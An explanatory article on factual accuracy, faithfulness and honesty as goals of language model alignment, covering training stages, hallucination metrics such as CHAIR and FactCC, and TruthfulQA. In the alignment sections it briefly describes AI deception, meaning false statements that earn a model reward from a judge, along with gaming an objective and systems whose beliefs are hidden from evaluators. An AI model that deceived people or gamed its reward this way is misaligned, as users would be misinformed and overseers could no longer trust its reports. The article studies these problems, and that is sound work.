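# Factual accuracy and faithfulness to inputs as goals of language model alignment

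## Background: what it means for an answer to be faithful, true or honest

Factual accuracy and faithfulness to inputs are two goals in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An answer is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the material the model was given to report or use, such as a document, an image or a set of search results. One answer can meet both goals when the material is correct, but the goals can conflict when it is wrong. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a short history of Paris that dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899 instead of 1889. The model would repeat an error if it copied the date, but it would misreport the document if it corrected the date without saying so.

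Researchers usually call both factual errors and unfaithfulness to inputs "hallucination", though they define the word in conflicting ways. Many of them also treat factual accuracy and faithfulness as part of AI alignment. In the broad sense, alignment means that a system does what people intend, so *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) can list factually incorrect and unfaithful answers among alignment's main concerns. In the narrow sense, it means that a system has the objectives its operator intends, regardless of what it knows or can do. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) leans somewhat towards this narrow sense, giving more weight to objectives than to capabilities.

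### How developers make a language model, and what each stage rewards

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, $P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n)$. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so the answer grows one token at a time. Training means adjusting the weights to raise a measured score. Developers train a model in several stages with different scores, and a stage rewards truth directly only if they design it to.

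In the first stage, pretraining, the network is scored on the probability it gave to each next token in an enormous body of human text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If a page dates the tower to 1899, the network scores well for predicting "1899", even if that date is wrong. A mistake that many people write down is therefore a good prediction. *AI Deception* (2023) points out that mimicking text and accurately modelling the world are different goals, and *TruthfulQA* (2021) says that models trained this way "do not directly learn to be truthful".

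Language models learn many facts during pretraining, since knowing when a tower opened, for example, helps them predict the pages that mention it. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. But *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretrained model as a machine for completing text. A user who types a question wants an answer, which is only one way the text might continue.

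Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes that gap. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with example responses, and the model now scores well by reproducing those responses. The example itself is the target, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so the model scores just as well for reproducing a false sentence in an example as for reproducing a true one.

Developers check the examples to varying degrees. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of a family of models, so outsiders can see what one team rewarded. The team trained the versions that write out their reasoning before answering on about 2.3 million SFT examples, with many of the responses written by other language models. It ran generated programs against test cases and checked that responses to precise instructions followed them. It also filtered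 out unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition and mentions of other AI developers. The filters it lists don't include a general check that the statements in a chat answer are true.

Preference optimization usually comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model produces several responses to one prompt, and people rank them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the fine-tuned model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons.

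Either way, the score measures what a judge prefers. A comparison records only that response A beat response B, not by how much or whether A won because it was correct or because it read better. A judge who does not know when the tower opened has no way to favour the right date. Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but that model's biases may pass into the training.

In the *Olmo 3* data for the reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a related model more than fifty times smaller, without comparing the two responses. They did this because training their own model to imitate more of the larger model's responses made it worse, while training it on the contrast between good and poor responses made it better. The larger model is presumably more accurate on most questions, but where it had a date wrong and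 the smaller model had it right, the procedure rewarded the wrong date.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that this method can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. In the *Olmo 3* version, training skips any batch of attempts that all earn the same mark, because it contains no signal about which attempt to favour. If a model never produced "1889", this stage could not teach it the date. Developers working on reasoning and software agents often skip preference optimization and go straight to this stage.

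Checkable answers bring the reward closer to truth than anything earlier in the process, but the reward still depends on whether a checker judges that an answer matches a key. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), answers to one set of factual questions have to match the reference string exactly. For several other sets, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and replies "YES" or "NO". If the key gave 1899, an answer of 1899 would earn the reward even if it were wrong.

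The checkers also make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of widely used mathematics checkers, found that their reliability differed by 41 points, mostly because of how they handled blank spaces and much less because of the mathematics. Many requests also have no answer key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) classes open-ended chat as non-verifiable, and a summary of a history of Paris seems to belong in the same category. For such prompts, developers use a judge's score instead.

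The *Olmo 3* results suggest that models improve at what the training stages reward. Between the end of SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 77.9 to 88.2 on a test of following precise instructions and from 57.6 to 64.6 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, it rose from 20.8 to 24.7 after DPO, then fell to 23.7 after reinforcement learning, whose prompts covered mathematics, coding, instructions and general chat. The larger flagship model scored 96.2 on a mathematics benchmark, up from its predecessor's 49.2, but 30.9 on PopQA, down from 37.2. The two generations differ in pretraining data and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it does show that a model can improve greatly on checkable problems without getting better at recalling facts.

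### One wrong date, four answers

Take the summary of the history of Paris again, and four things the model might write.

"The tower opened in 1899" is faithful and false. It reports the document correctly and misinforms anyone who wants to know about the tower.

The summary "The tower opened in 1889" is true but unfaithful, because it corrects the date given in the document. Many users would be glad of the correction, but it would hide the error from an editor who had asked for the summary in order to check the document for mistakes.

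"The tower opened in 1925" is neither. It contradicts the document and the world, and no user could want it.

The answer "The document gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889" is both faithful to the document and factually accurate, and it shows the reader which date comes from the document and which is the correction. The first half alone would also be faithful, and true as a statement about the document, but it would leave an unsuspecting reader with the wrong date.

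Faithfulness is a relation between an output and an input, and factuality is a relation between an output and the world. Either can apply where the other does not. A summary of a novel can be faithful although none of the events took place. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower, answers that it wiped out the "Parisian tiger". No such animal is known to have existed, and there was no source document for the answer to be unfaithful to. (Some researchers also ask whether a model's written reasoning is "faithful" to the computation that produced its answer, which is a separate question.) A closely related word is grounding, which means that a specified source supports a claim, even if the source is wrong, as the history of Paris is about "1899".

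Truthfulness is a property of the system that produces the outputs. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on what standards society should set for AI speech, defines a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements. It emphasises avoiding "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. A model that repeats a document's wrong date for an obscure village church states a falsehood, but not a negligent one if it has good reason to trust the document and no other information. Repeating a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower is harder to excuse, because a model with the right date in its weights could have noticed the conflict.

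### Why honesty is a third thing

Honesty concerns the relation between what a model states and what the model itself represents as true. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) draws the line in this way: honesty asks a model to state what it believes, and truthfulness asks it to state what is objectively true. *Truthful AI* writes the strictest versions in logical notation, with a third property for accurate beliefs:

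- Truthful: $\forall S\,(\mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S))$
- Honest: $\forall S\,(\mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{believes}(S))$
- Undeluded: $\forall S\,(\mathrm{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S))$

An honest system says what it believes, so it is also truthful if its beliefs are accurate. If its beliefs are mistaken, it can say false things while still being honest. A system can also be truthful without being honest, by saying true things it does not believe.

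Two models could each give these four answers. One represents 1889 as the year the tower opened, and the other represents 1899, perhaps because the pages it trained on contained the same error as the document. The answers would be judged differently depending on which model gave them.

| Answer | Model that represents 1889 as true | Model that represents 1899 as true |
|---|---|---|
| "The tower opened in 1899" | Dishonest | Honest but mistaken |
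| "The tower opened in 1889" | Honest | Dishonest, although true |
| "The tower opened in 1925" | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| "The document gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889" | Honest | Dishonest, although true |

These verdicts assume that each sentence about the tower is the model's own assertion. A reader of a summary might well take the first answer as a report of what the document contains, and the answer would then be honest for both models.

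The output "1899" alone is not enough to tell which model produced it, but more questions can help. A researcher could remove the document and ask for the opening date in twenty different wordings. If the model answered 1889 every time, that would be good evidence that it did not represent the date in its summary as true. It would not be proof, since the presence of the document may change what the model represents while it writes. *Alignment for Honesty* relies on this sort of indirect evidence. Its working hypothesis is that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. That seems a sensible guess for "1925", but a less safe one for an error that is widespread in the training text.

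It is not settled what it would mean for a language model to have a belief. *Truthful AI* suggests that a good way of ascribing beliefs would predict how the system behaves when it is acting competently, and would correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. The paper doubts that anyone could check this for an arbitrary system. It also objects to relying on honesty alone, because a system under pressure to be honest while stating something false can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. The paper therefore prefers to set standards for truthfulness, which a third party can assess without looking inside the model. It admits that someone must then decide what is true, and that every mechanism for deciding will make errors.

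Honesty also covers how sure a model is. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge, which includes recognising what one does not know, and self-expression, the ability to express what one knows faithfully. *BeHonest* (2024) adds consistency, so a model would fall short if it answered 1889 to one user and 1899 to another because of an irrelevant change in wording.

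A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it gives the opening dates of a hundred towers with 80 per cent confidence in each, about eighty should be correct. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A model can also know little and still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it reports 30 per cent confidence in every answer and is right three times in ten. Wording can imply confidence even when none is stated, as when an unqualified "The tower opened in 1899" suggests near certainty. *Truthful AI* argues that in some contexts even a statement more likely true than false could be unacceptable if its wording suggested far more confidence than it deserved.

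A model that is unsure can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". In the summary, it might leave the date out or add that the date needs checking. Abstention avoids falsehood but makes the model less useful, and a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially satisfies all three of the formulas above. *Truthful AI* therefore recommends that developers raise both the probability that what a model states is true and the probability that it will state a truth when someone asks for it.

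## 2018 to 2020: hallucination as departure from the source

In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first a favourable term, used for programs that fill in plausible detail missing from a picture, such as a low-resolution photograph (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). By 2018 researchers also used it for an error in models whose only task was to render an input in another form, such as captioning an image or summarising an article. Such a model failed if its output departed from the input, even if the output was true.

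Researchers were concerned about summaries that departed from their source slightly before they began calling the problem "hallucination". *Faithful to the Original* (2017) called them "fake summaries" and reported that a model given both the source sentence and a list of facts extracted from it produced 80 per cent fewer of them.

### Captions that name absent objects

Researchers usually scored a captioning model by comparing its captions with ones people had written for the same images. CIDEr, a common score of this type, rises as the wording gets closer to the human captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, showed that a caption could score well on CIDEr while naming an object that was not in the image. Given a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, one model added that she was sitting on a bench. There was no bench, but the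 caption scored about 60 per cent higher than another model's, which mentioned only the woman and the phone.

They proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two forms. One counts objects and the other counts captions:

- $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \dfrac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$
- $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \dfrac{\text{number of captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{number of all captions}}$

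CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object that are labeled in the image collection MSCOCO, such as people, dogs and laptops. Software uses a list of synonyms to find the objects mentioned in each caption, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present in an image if the labels or the human captions for that image include it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people rarely mention everything in a scene.

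Here is the calculation for four made-up captions.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman with a phone" | person, phone | none |
| "A cat on a bed next to a laptop" | cat, bed, laptop | laptop |
| "A man at a table with a bowl and a fork" | person, table, bowl, fork | table, fork |
| "A dog on a beach" | dog | none |

The captions mention ten objects, three of them absent, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 3/10, or 30 per cent. Two of the four captions contain an absent object, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 50 per cent. If the third image had contained a fork, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ would fall to 20 per cent, but $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ would not change, because the caption would still mention an absent table. The beach is not counted because it is not one of the 80 objects. Neither metric penalizes omissions or wrong details, such as calling a brown dog white.

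On the main set of test images, between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions named an absent object, depending on the model. Models with better standard scores usually hallucinated less, but this was often not true of models given self-critical training, a popular method that used reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr directly. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models with and without it. CIDEr rose in all five, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in one. In the worst case, a model called TopDown improved from 107.6 to 117.2 on CIDEr while that share rose from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. Another method trained a model to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. It lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3, but also reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent.

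Rohrbach and colleagues studied why captioning models mention objects that aren't in the image. They compared these errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one that was given only the image and one that was given only the preceding words. The captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word-only model's predictions, so they seem to have been completing familiar sentences instead of describing the image. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", for instance, "fork" is a good guess from the words alone. The most commonly hallucinated object was the dining table, often after the word "sitting".

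CHAIR is still used to evaluate models newer than those it was built for. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports both forms of the metric, now for descriptions of up to 512 tokens, though image benchmarks introduced since CHAIR test much more than whether an object is present.

### Summaries that say more than the article

News articles cover too much for a list of 80 objects to capture, so people had to check summaries against the articles. Some summarization models copied whole sentences from the article, which kept their summaries largely faithful. Abstractive models wrote new sentences, and *FEQA* (2020) found that they made errors more often as they copied less.

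Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran a large human study of such errors. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles in which the journalist's introductory sentence serves as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. They picked 500 articles at random and took five summaries of each: the journalist's own and one from each of four models. Three were trained only on XSum, while the fourth, BertS2S, started from BERT, a pretrained network.

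Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs and marked any words in the summary that the article did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article were allowed. The annotators had instructions to ignore the quality of the writing, and they sorted what they marked into two kinds:

- An **intrinsic** hallucination misuses material from the article. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor".
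- An **extrinsic** hallucination brings in material that the article does not contain. Another summary of the same article gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name "Nigel".

A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination, so the columns overlap.

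| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

An introduction often states a fact, such as a full name or a date, that the article never repeats, so the journalists' high score is not a sign of careless reporting. But the models had trained on these introductions as examples of good summaries, which probably taught them to add details missing from the source, even though they lacked the journalists' knowledge. The training examples do not fully explain the models' hallucinations, however, since the models produced intrinsic ones more than twice as often as the journalists did.

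For the last column, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each hallucinated summary was true. Across the four models combined, they judged only about 6 per cent of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations to be true, and even for BertS2S about 10 per cent. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

That probably overstates how often a single addition was wrong, because the annotators judged whole summaries, and a summary with one true addition and one false one failed. Maynez and colleagues give an example from a model they left out of the human study. Its summary correctly added that the London election was in 2016 but also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin.

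### Entailment as an automatic check

Human annotation was too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, so a summary with a factual error can still score well. For example, "The tower opened in 1899" shares four of its five words with "The tower opened in 1889".

Maynez and colleagues tried textual entailment instead. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should also accept the second. They gave the article and the summary to a classifier trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, and used the probability of entailment as a score. They then compared this score and several others with the human judgements using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

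| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment's correlation was more than twice that of word overlap, but at 0.431 it was still only moderate. The question-answering method did worst. It generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gave the same answers. A false summary could pass by luck. One summary wrongly reported that a coal mine had collapsed, but the question generated from it was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the article mentioned coal.

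The entailment score was somewhat useful for choosing summaries. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked the summary with the highest score from the four models. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5 per cent were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for BertS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warned that a model could score well by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

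Another approach was to train a checker specifically for summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made their training data automatically by altering sentences from source documents. Negating a sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun gave an inconsistent example, while translating it into another language and back gave a consistent one. Their checker, FactCC, substantially outperformed models trained on standard entailment data. But *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) notes that FactCC failed on highly abstractive summaries. A plausible reason is that its training examples stayed close to the wording of the source. This limitation is serious if most errors occur in abstractive summaries.

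### Whether a true addition is a fault

Maynez and colleagues' study counted any words the article didn't support as a hallucination, so "2016" was one even though the election did take place in 2016. One reason for this strictness is that a true addition, like the silently corrected date of the Eiffel Tower, still misinforms readers about what the article says. Another is that anyone with the article can check whether it supports a statement, whereas checking whether an addition is true requires evidence from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treated such additions with caution for this second reason.

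Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations are acceptable if they are true and make a summary better, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) supports this view with the example of an article that referred only to "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps readers who have never heard of him.

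Cao and colleagues also counted additions one at a time. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that BART, a newer pretrained model, wrote of XSum articles. Leaving aside 55 intrinsic errors, the articles did not support 862 of these items, of which 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The share of true additions was far higher than in the earlier study, but the model was different and the count covered only these items, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from judging additions separately.

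The argument for allowing additions works only if they are usually true. About half of the unsupported names and dates in BART's summaries were correct, and nothing in the summaries showed readers which ones.

Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two automatically. For each item $e$, they compared its probability given only the surrounding summary $c$, $P(e \mid c)$, with its probability given the source article $S$ as well, $P(e \mid c, S)$. If the article hardly raised the probability, the item was more likely to be false. A classifier using these two probabilities, and whether the item appeared in the article, correctly classified 91 per cent of test items as true or false. However, about 85 per cent of all the items they labelled, apart from the intrinsic errors, were true, so a rule that called everything true would have been nearly as accurate.

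### The same distinction in other tasks

The survey by Ji and colleagues extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations from summarization to dialogue, question answering, translation, image captioning and the description of data tables. It also reworded the definitions, so that an intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is output that the source can neither support nor contradict.

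The old and new wordings usually give the same classification, but not always. Maynez and colleagues classed the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as an intrinsic hallucination because it rearranged material from the article. But they said only that the article did not confirm the phrase, which would seem to make it extrinsic under the new wording.

The new wording was easy to apply when there was a definite source. If a table gives a basketball team 18 wins and 5 losses, reporting "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination, and claiming that the team won its last two games is extrinsic if the table doesn't include those games. In a description of a photograph of a closed chest of drawers, mentioning a football on top would be intrinsic, since the photograph shows there isn't one, but mentioning letters inside would be extrinsic, since the inside isn't visible. Researchers tolerated very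 little hallucination in summaries and descriptions of data, and more in casual conversation, where an engaging reply may need to bring in something new.

Question answering fitted less well, and Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination there. They noted that research mainly dealt with intrinsic hallucination and treated world knowledge as the "source". If world knowledge is the source, contradicting it means being factually wrong, and the difference between faithfulness and factuality disappears. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" remain in use, for instance in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), but some later authors changed what counts as the source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) treats extrinsic hallucinations as outputs that the training data does not support.

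## 2021 to 2022: truthfulness becomes a goal of alignment

Researchers in captioning and summarization saw hallucination as a flaw in generated text, while alignment researchers mostly worried about systems that take actions for people and might pursue the wrong objective. The two fields began to overlap in 2021, after OpenAI's GPT-3, which had up to 175 billion parameters (weights), had shown that one program could attempt almost any task described in words. People often asked GPT-3 questions without giving it a source document, so it mattered whether its answers were true and whether anything in its training favoured true answers.

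### False statements as a mistake in the specification

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind argued that alignment research had neglected systems that act only by producing text. Most earlier work assumed an agent that acts in the physical world. They also disputed an influential earlier paper's claim that systems that only speak could do relatively little harm.

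In "Alignment of Language Agents" (2021), Kenton et al. used "alignment" in the broad sense and attributed much unwanted behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what a designer intended and what the designer built. A designer can misspecify the training data, the training process or the behaviour wanted in unfamiliar situations. Their example of misspecified data was the web text used to train large language models, which contains biases and factual inaccuracies. Filtering removes some of these, but they expected others to remain. They also warned that text written by language models would enter later training sets and make later models more confident in their own output.

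This was a modest way for factual error to enter the alignment literature. It appeared as a fault in the data, and was not one of the four behavioural problems that Kenton and colleagues discussed at length: deception, manipulation, harmful content, and gaming an objective by scoring well on it without doing what the designer wanted. The closest of the four is deception. Adapting a definition from research on animal signals, they held that an AI system deceives a person if three conditions hold:

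1. The person registers something, Y, from the system. Y can include the system's silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

The system need not intend anything. "Benefit" can mean a better score on the objective the designer gave it, such as a higher reward. A false statement that brings the system no benefit is an error. Kenton and colleagues distinguished errors from false statements that benefit the system because designers can control what a system is rewarded for, while errors have many causes, including chance, and may never disappear entirely.

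The same false statement can therefore be either an error or a deception. If a model states that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 because it learned the date from an inaccurate web page, that is an error. Now suppose a judge who doesn't know the date prefers a confident "1899" to a hesitant "1889", and this preference raises the model's reward. By the definition above, the false date would seem to count as deception, even if the model doesn't know it is false.

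### A test built from human misconceptions

*TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in September 2021, measured how often models repeat falsehoods that people believe. The paper distinguishes these from ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 (the correct product is 152,643). A model that had learned more from its training data would probably make fewer mistakes like this. But if the training text often repeats a myth, a model that has learned the text well becomes more likely to repeat the myth. The paper calls such an answer an "imitative falsehood", meaning a false answer that is highly probable given the training text.

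Lin, Hilton and Evans looked for questions that would produce imitative falsehoods by writing ones that some people would get wrong and testing them on the largest GPT-3 model. They discarded any question it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help.

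TruthfulQA grades answers against a strict standard of literal truth, so a claim that holds only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false. An answer passes if it avoids stating a falsehood, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100 per cent for truthfulness. TruthfulQA therefore also scores whether each answer is informative.

The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person who answered a sample of 250 with internet access. The model gave answers that were both true and informative 21 per cent of the time, and the person did so 87 per cent of the time. The human figure comes from a single participant, and another outside researcher disagreed with 7 per cent of a sample of the reference answers, but neither problem is large enough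 to explain the gap.

The finding that attracted most attention was that larger models did worse. These are the percentages for GPT-3 with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

The first column falls steadily, but the last one does not. Small models avoided falsehoods partly by saying little. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything in a smashed one, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest model in the study, a question-answering system with 60 million parameters, gave truthful answers 58 per cent of the time, matching the best GPT-3 result, but only 8 per cent of its answers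 were both true and informative. So the smaller models stated fewer falsehoods but weren't better sources of information.

The choice of questions could also have exaggerated the decline in truthfulness with model size, since Lin, Hilton and Evans had removed the questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right. On the 380 questions they hadn't filtered, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for the smallest model, 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for the largest. Most of the decline therefore remained, but not the drop from the 6.7-billion-parameter model to the largest. A separate family of models, which wasn't used in the filtering, fell from 43.6 per cent truthful at its smallest size to 26.8 per cent at its largest.

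TruthfulQA also tested models on versions of its questions with one to three words changed to make them ordinary trivia. Larger models were more truthful on these versions. This is good evidence that larger models did worse on the original questions because of the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports results for newer models, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's InstructGPT and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the decline with size reversed among the largest of these models, though scores rose very slowly. A simple extrapolation gave an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters a score of only 48 per cent, against 95 per cent for people. Changes in training helped more than size did. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless conversations came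 before every exchange. Without that training, its larger models scored lower than its smaller ones, as with GPT-3. WebGPT, which could search the web, scored highest on written answers but still fell well short of the human participant.

A high score is harder to interpret for models trained since then, because Lin, Hilton and Evans put the questions and reference answers online, and a later model may have seen them during pretraining. Their automatic grader, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, agreed with human judgements 90 to 96 per cent of the time, but it struggled with answers of several sentences and marked some carefully qualified true answers as false. Modern chatbots often write such answers. Even an accurate high score would be little evidence of truthfulness on specialised subjects or in long articles, which the test does not cover.

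### The case for judging statements instead of beliefs

*Truthful AI* appeared a month later, with Evans as lead author. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

The acceptable likelihood that a statement is false can vary with the context. Whether the system could feasibly have recognized that a statement was likely to be false depends on the information it had, how well current AI understands the topic, and the standards of evidence in that field. The system's reason for making the statement does not matter. Because the test is based on current AI, a mistake that is excusable one year could be negligent a few years later.

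The paper raises several objections to a rule about honesty. A system might come to believe convenient falsehoods. A developer who wanted a system to lie could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could establish what it believed. Training could also make a system's beliefs hard to read without anyone intending it, if that earned the system more reward.

It may also be unclear whose beliefs determine whether a statement is honest. The paper gives the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but the company has misled its audience. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way, even if no identifiable part of it said anything it disbelieved. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built most of the network could still be responsible if the network as a whole could clearly have avoided the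 falsehood.

These objections apply to relying on honesty alone. *Truthful AI* still describes a role for certifying particular kinds of system as honest within a broader standard.

Judging statements is difficult partly because evaluators must take a view on disputed questions. The paper suggests that they could penalise overconfident claims on either side, for example about the effect of minimum wages on employment, and allow suitably cautious ones. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, so long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The paper concedes that a skilled deceiver might still mislead people with cautious wording, and suggests that standards could require a system that departs from the consensus to state what the consensus is.

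A system can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell, and the rule against negligent falsehoods does not forbid that. The proposed remedy is to ask the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after a day of independent research. A system that had left out something important would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that evaluators could catch. This works only if the system knows enough to answer and people distrust any system that refuses.

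The paper described truthfulness and alignment as distinct research problems, but predicted that progress on either would help with the other.

### Honesty as one of three alignment goals

Two months later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", or HHH. They chose this wording because it was easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned system.

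In their notes on honesty, they wrote that the system should, at the most basic level, give accurate information. It should also be calibrated and express uncertainty without misleading people. They considered it crucial that the system be honest about what it knows and can do. Ideally, it would also be honest about its internal state, as far as that information is available to it.

Askell and colleagues' notion of honesty is much wider than the one in *Truthful AI*. A system that mistakenly but sincerely believes the tower opened in 1899, and says so, is honest by that paper's definition but fails at the most basic part of honesty as Askell and colleagues describe it. Developers have reason to prefer the wider notion, since a wrong date misinforms users whatever the model believes. It also makes progress easier to pursue. Askell and colleagues thought honesty was more objective than helpfulness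 or harmlessness, so developers might train some of it without human judges, for instance by checking calibration on factual claims or by letting a model search for information.

Askell and colleagues tested a simple way to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed these before the user's request. Models of up to 52 billion parameters then chose better responses more often on the team's HHH questions, and the larger models lost little or no ability on other tasks. But a model may copy the way an honest assistant talks without being honest itself. The team worried about this "honest-seeming facade". For example, a model might imply that it can book a flight, which would be honest from a human assistant but not from a model that has no way to make bookings.

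### InstructGPT: both goals in one evaluation

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the HHH goals to a model that OpenAI's customers were using. They fine-tuned GPT-3 with human feedback to produce InstructGPT. In their account, a user's intentions include implicit ones, such as wanting a true answer, so a model that makes things up fails to do what the user wants.

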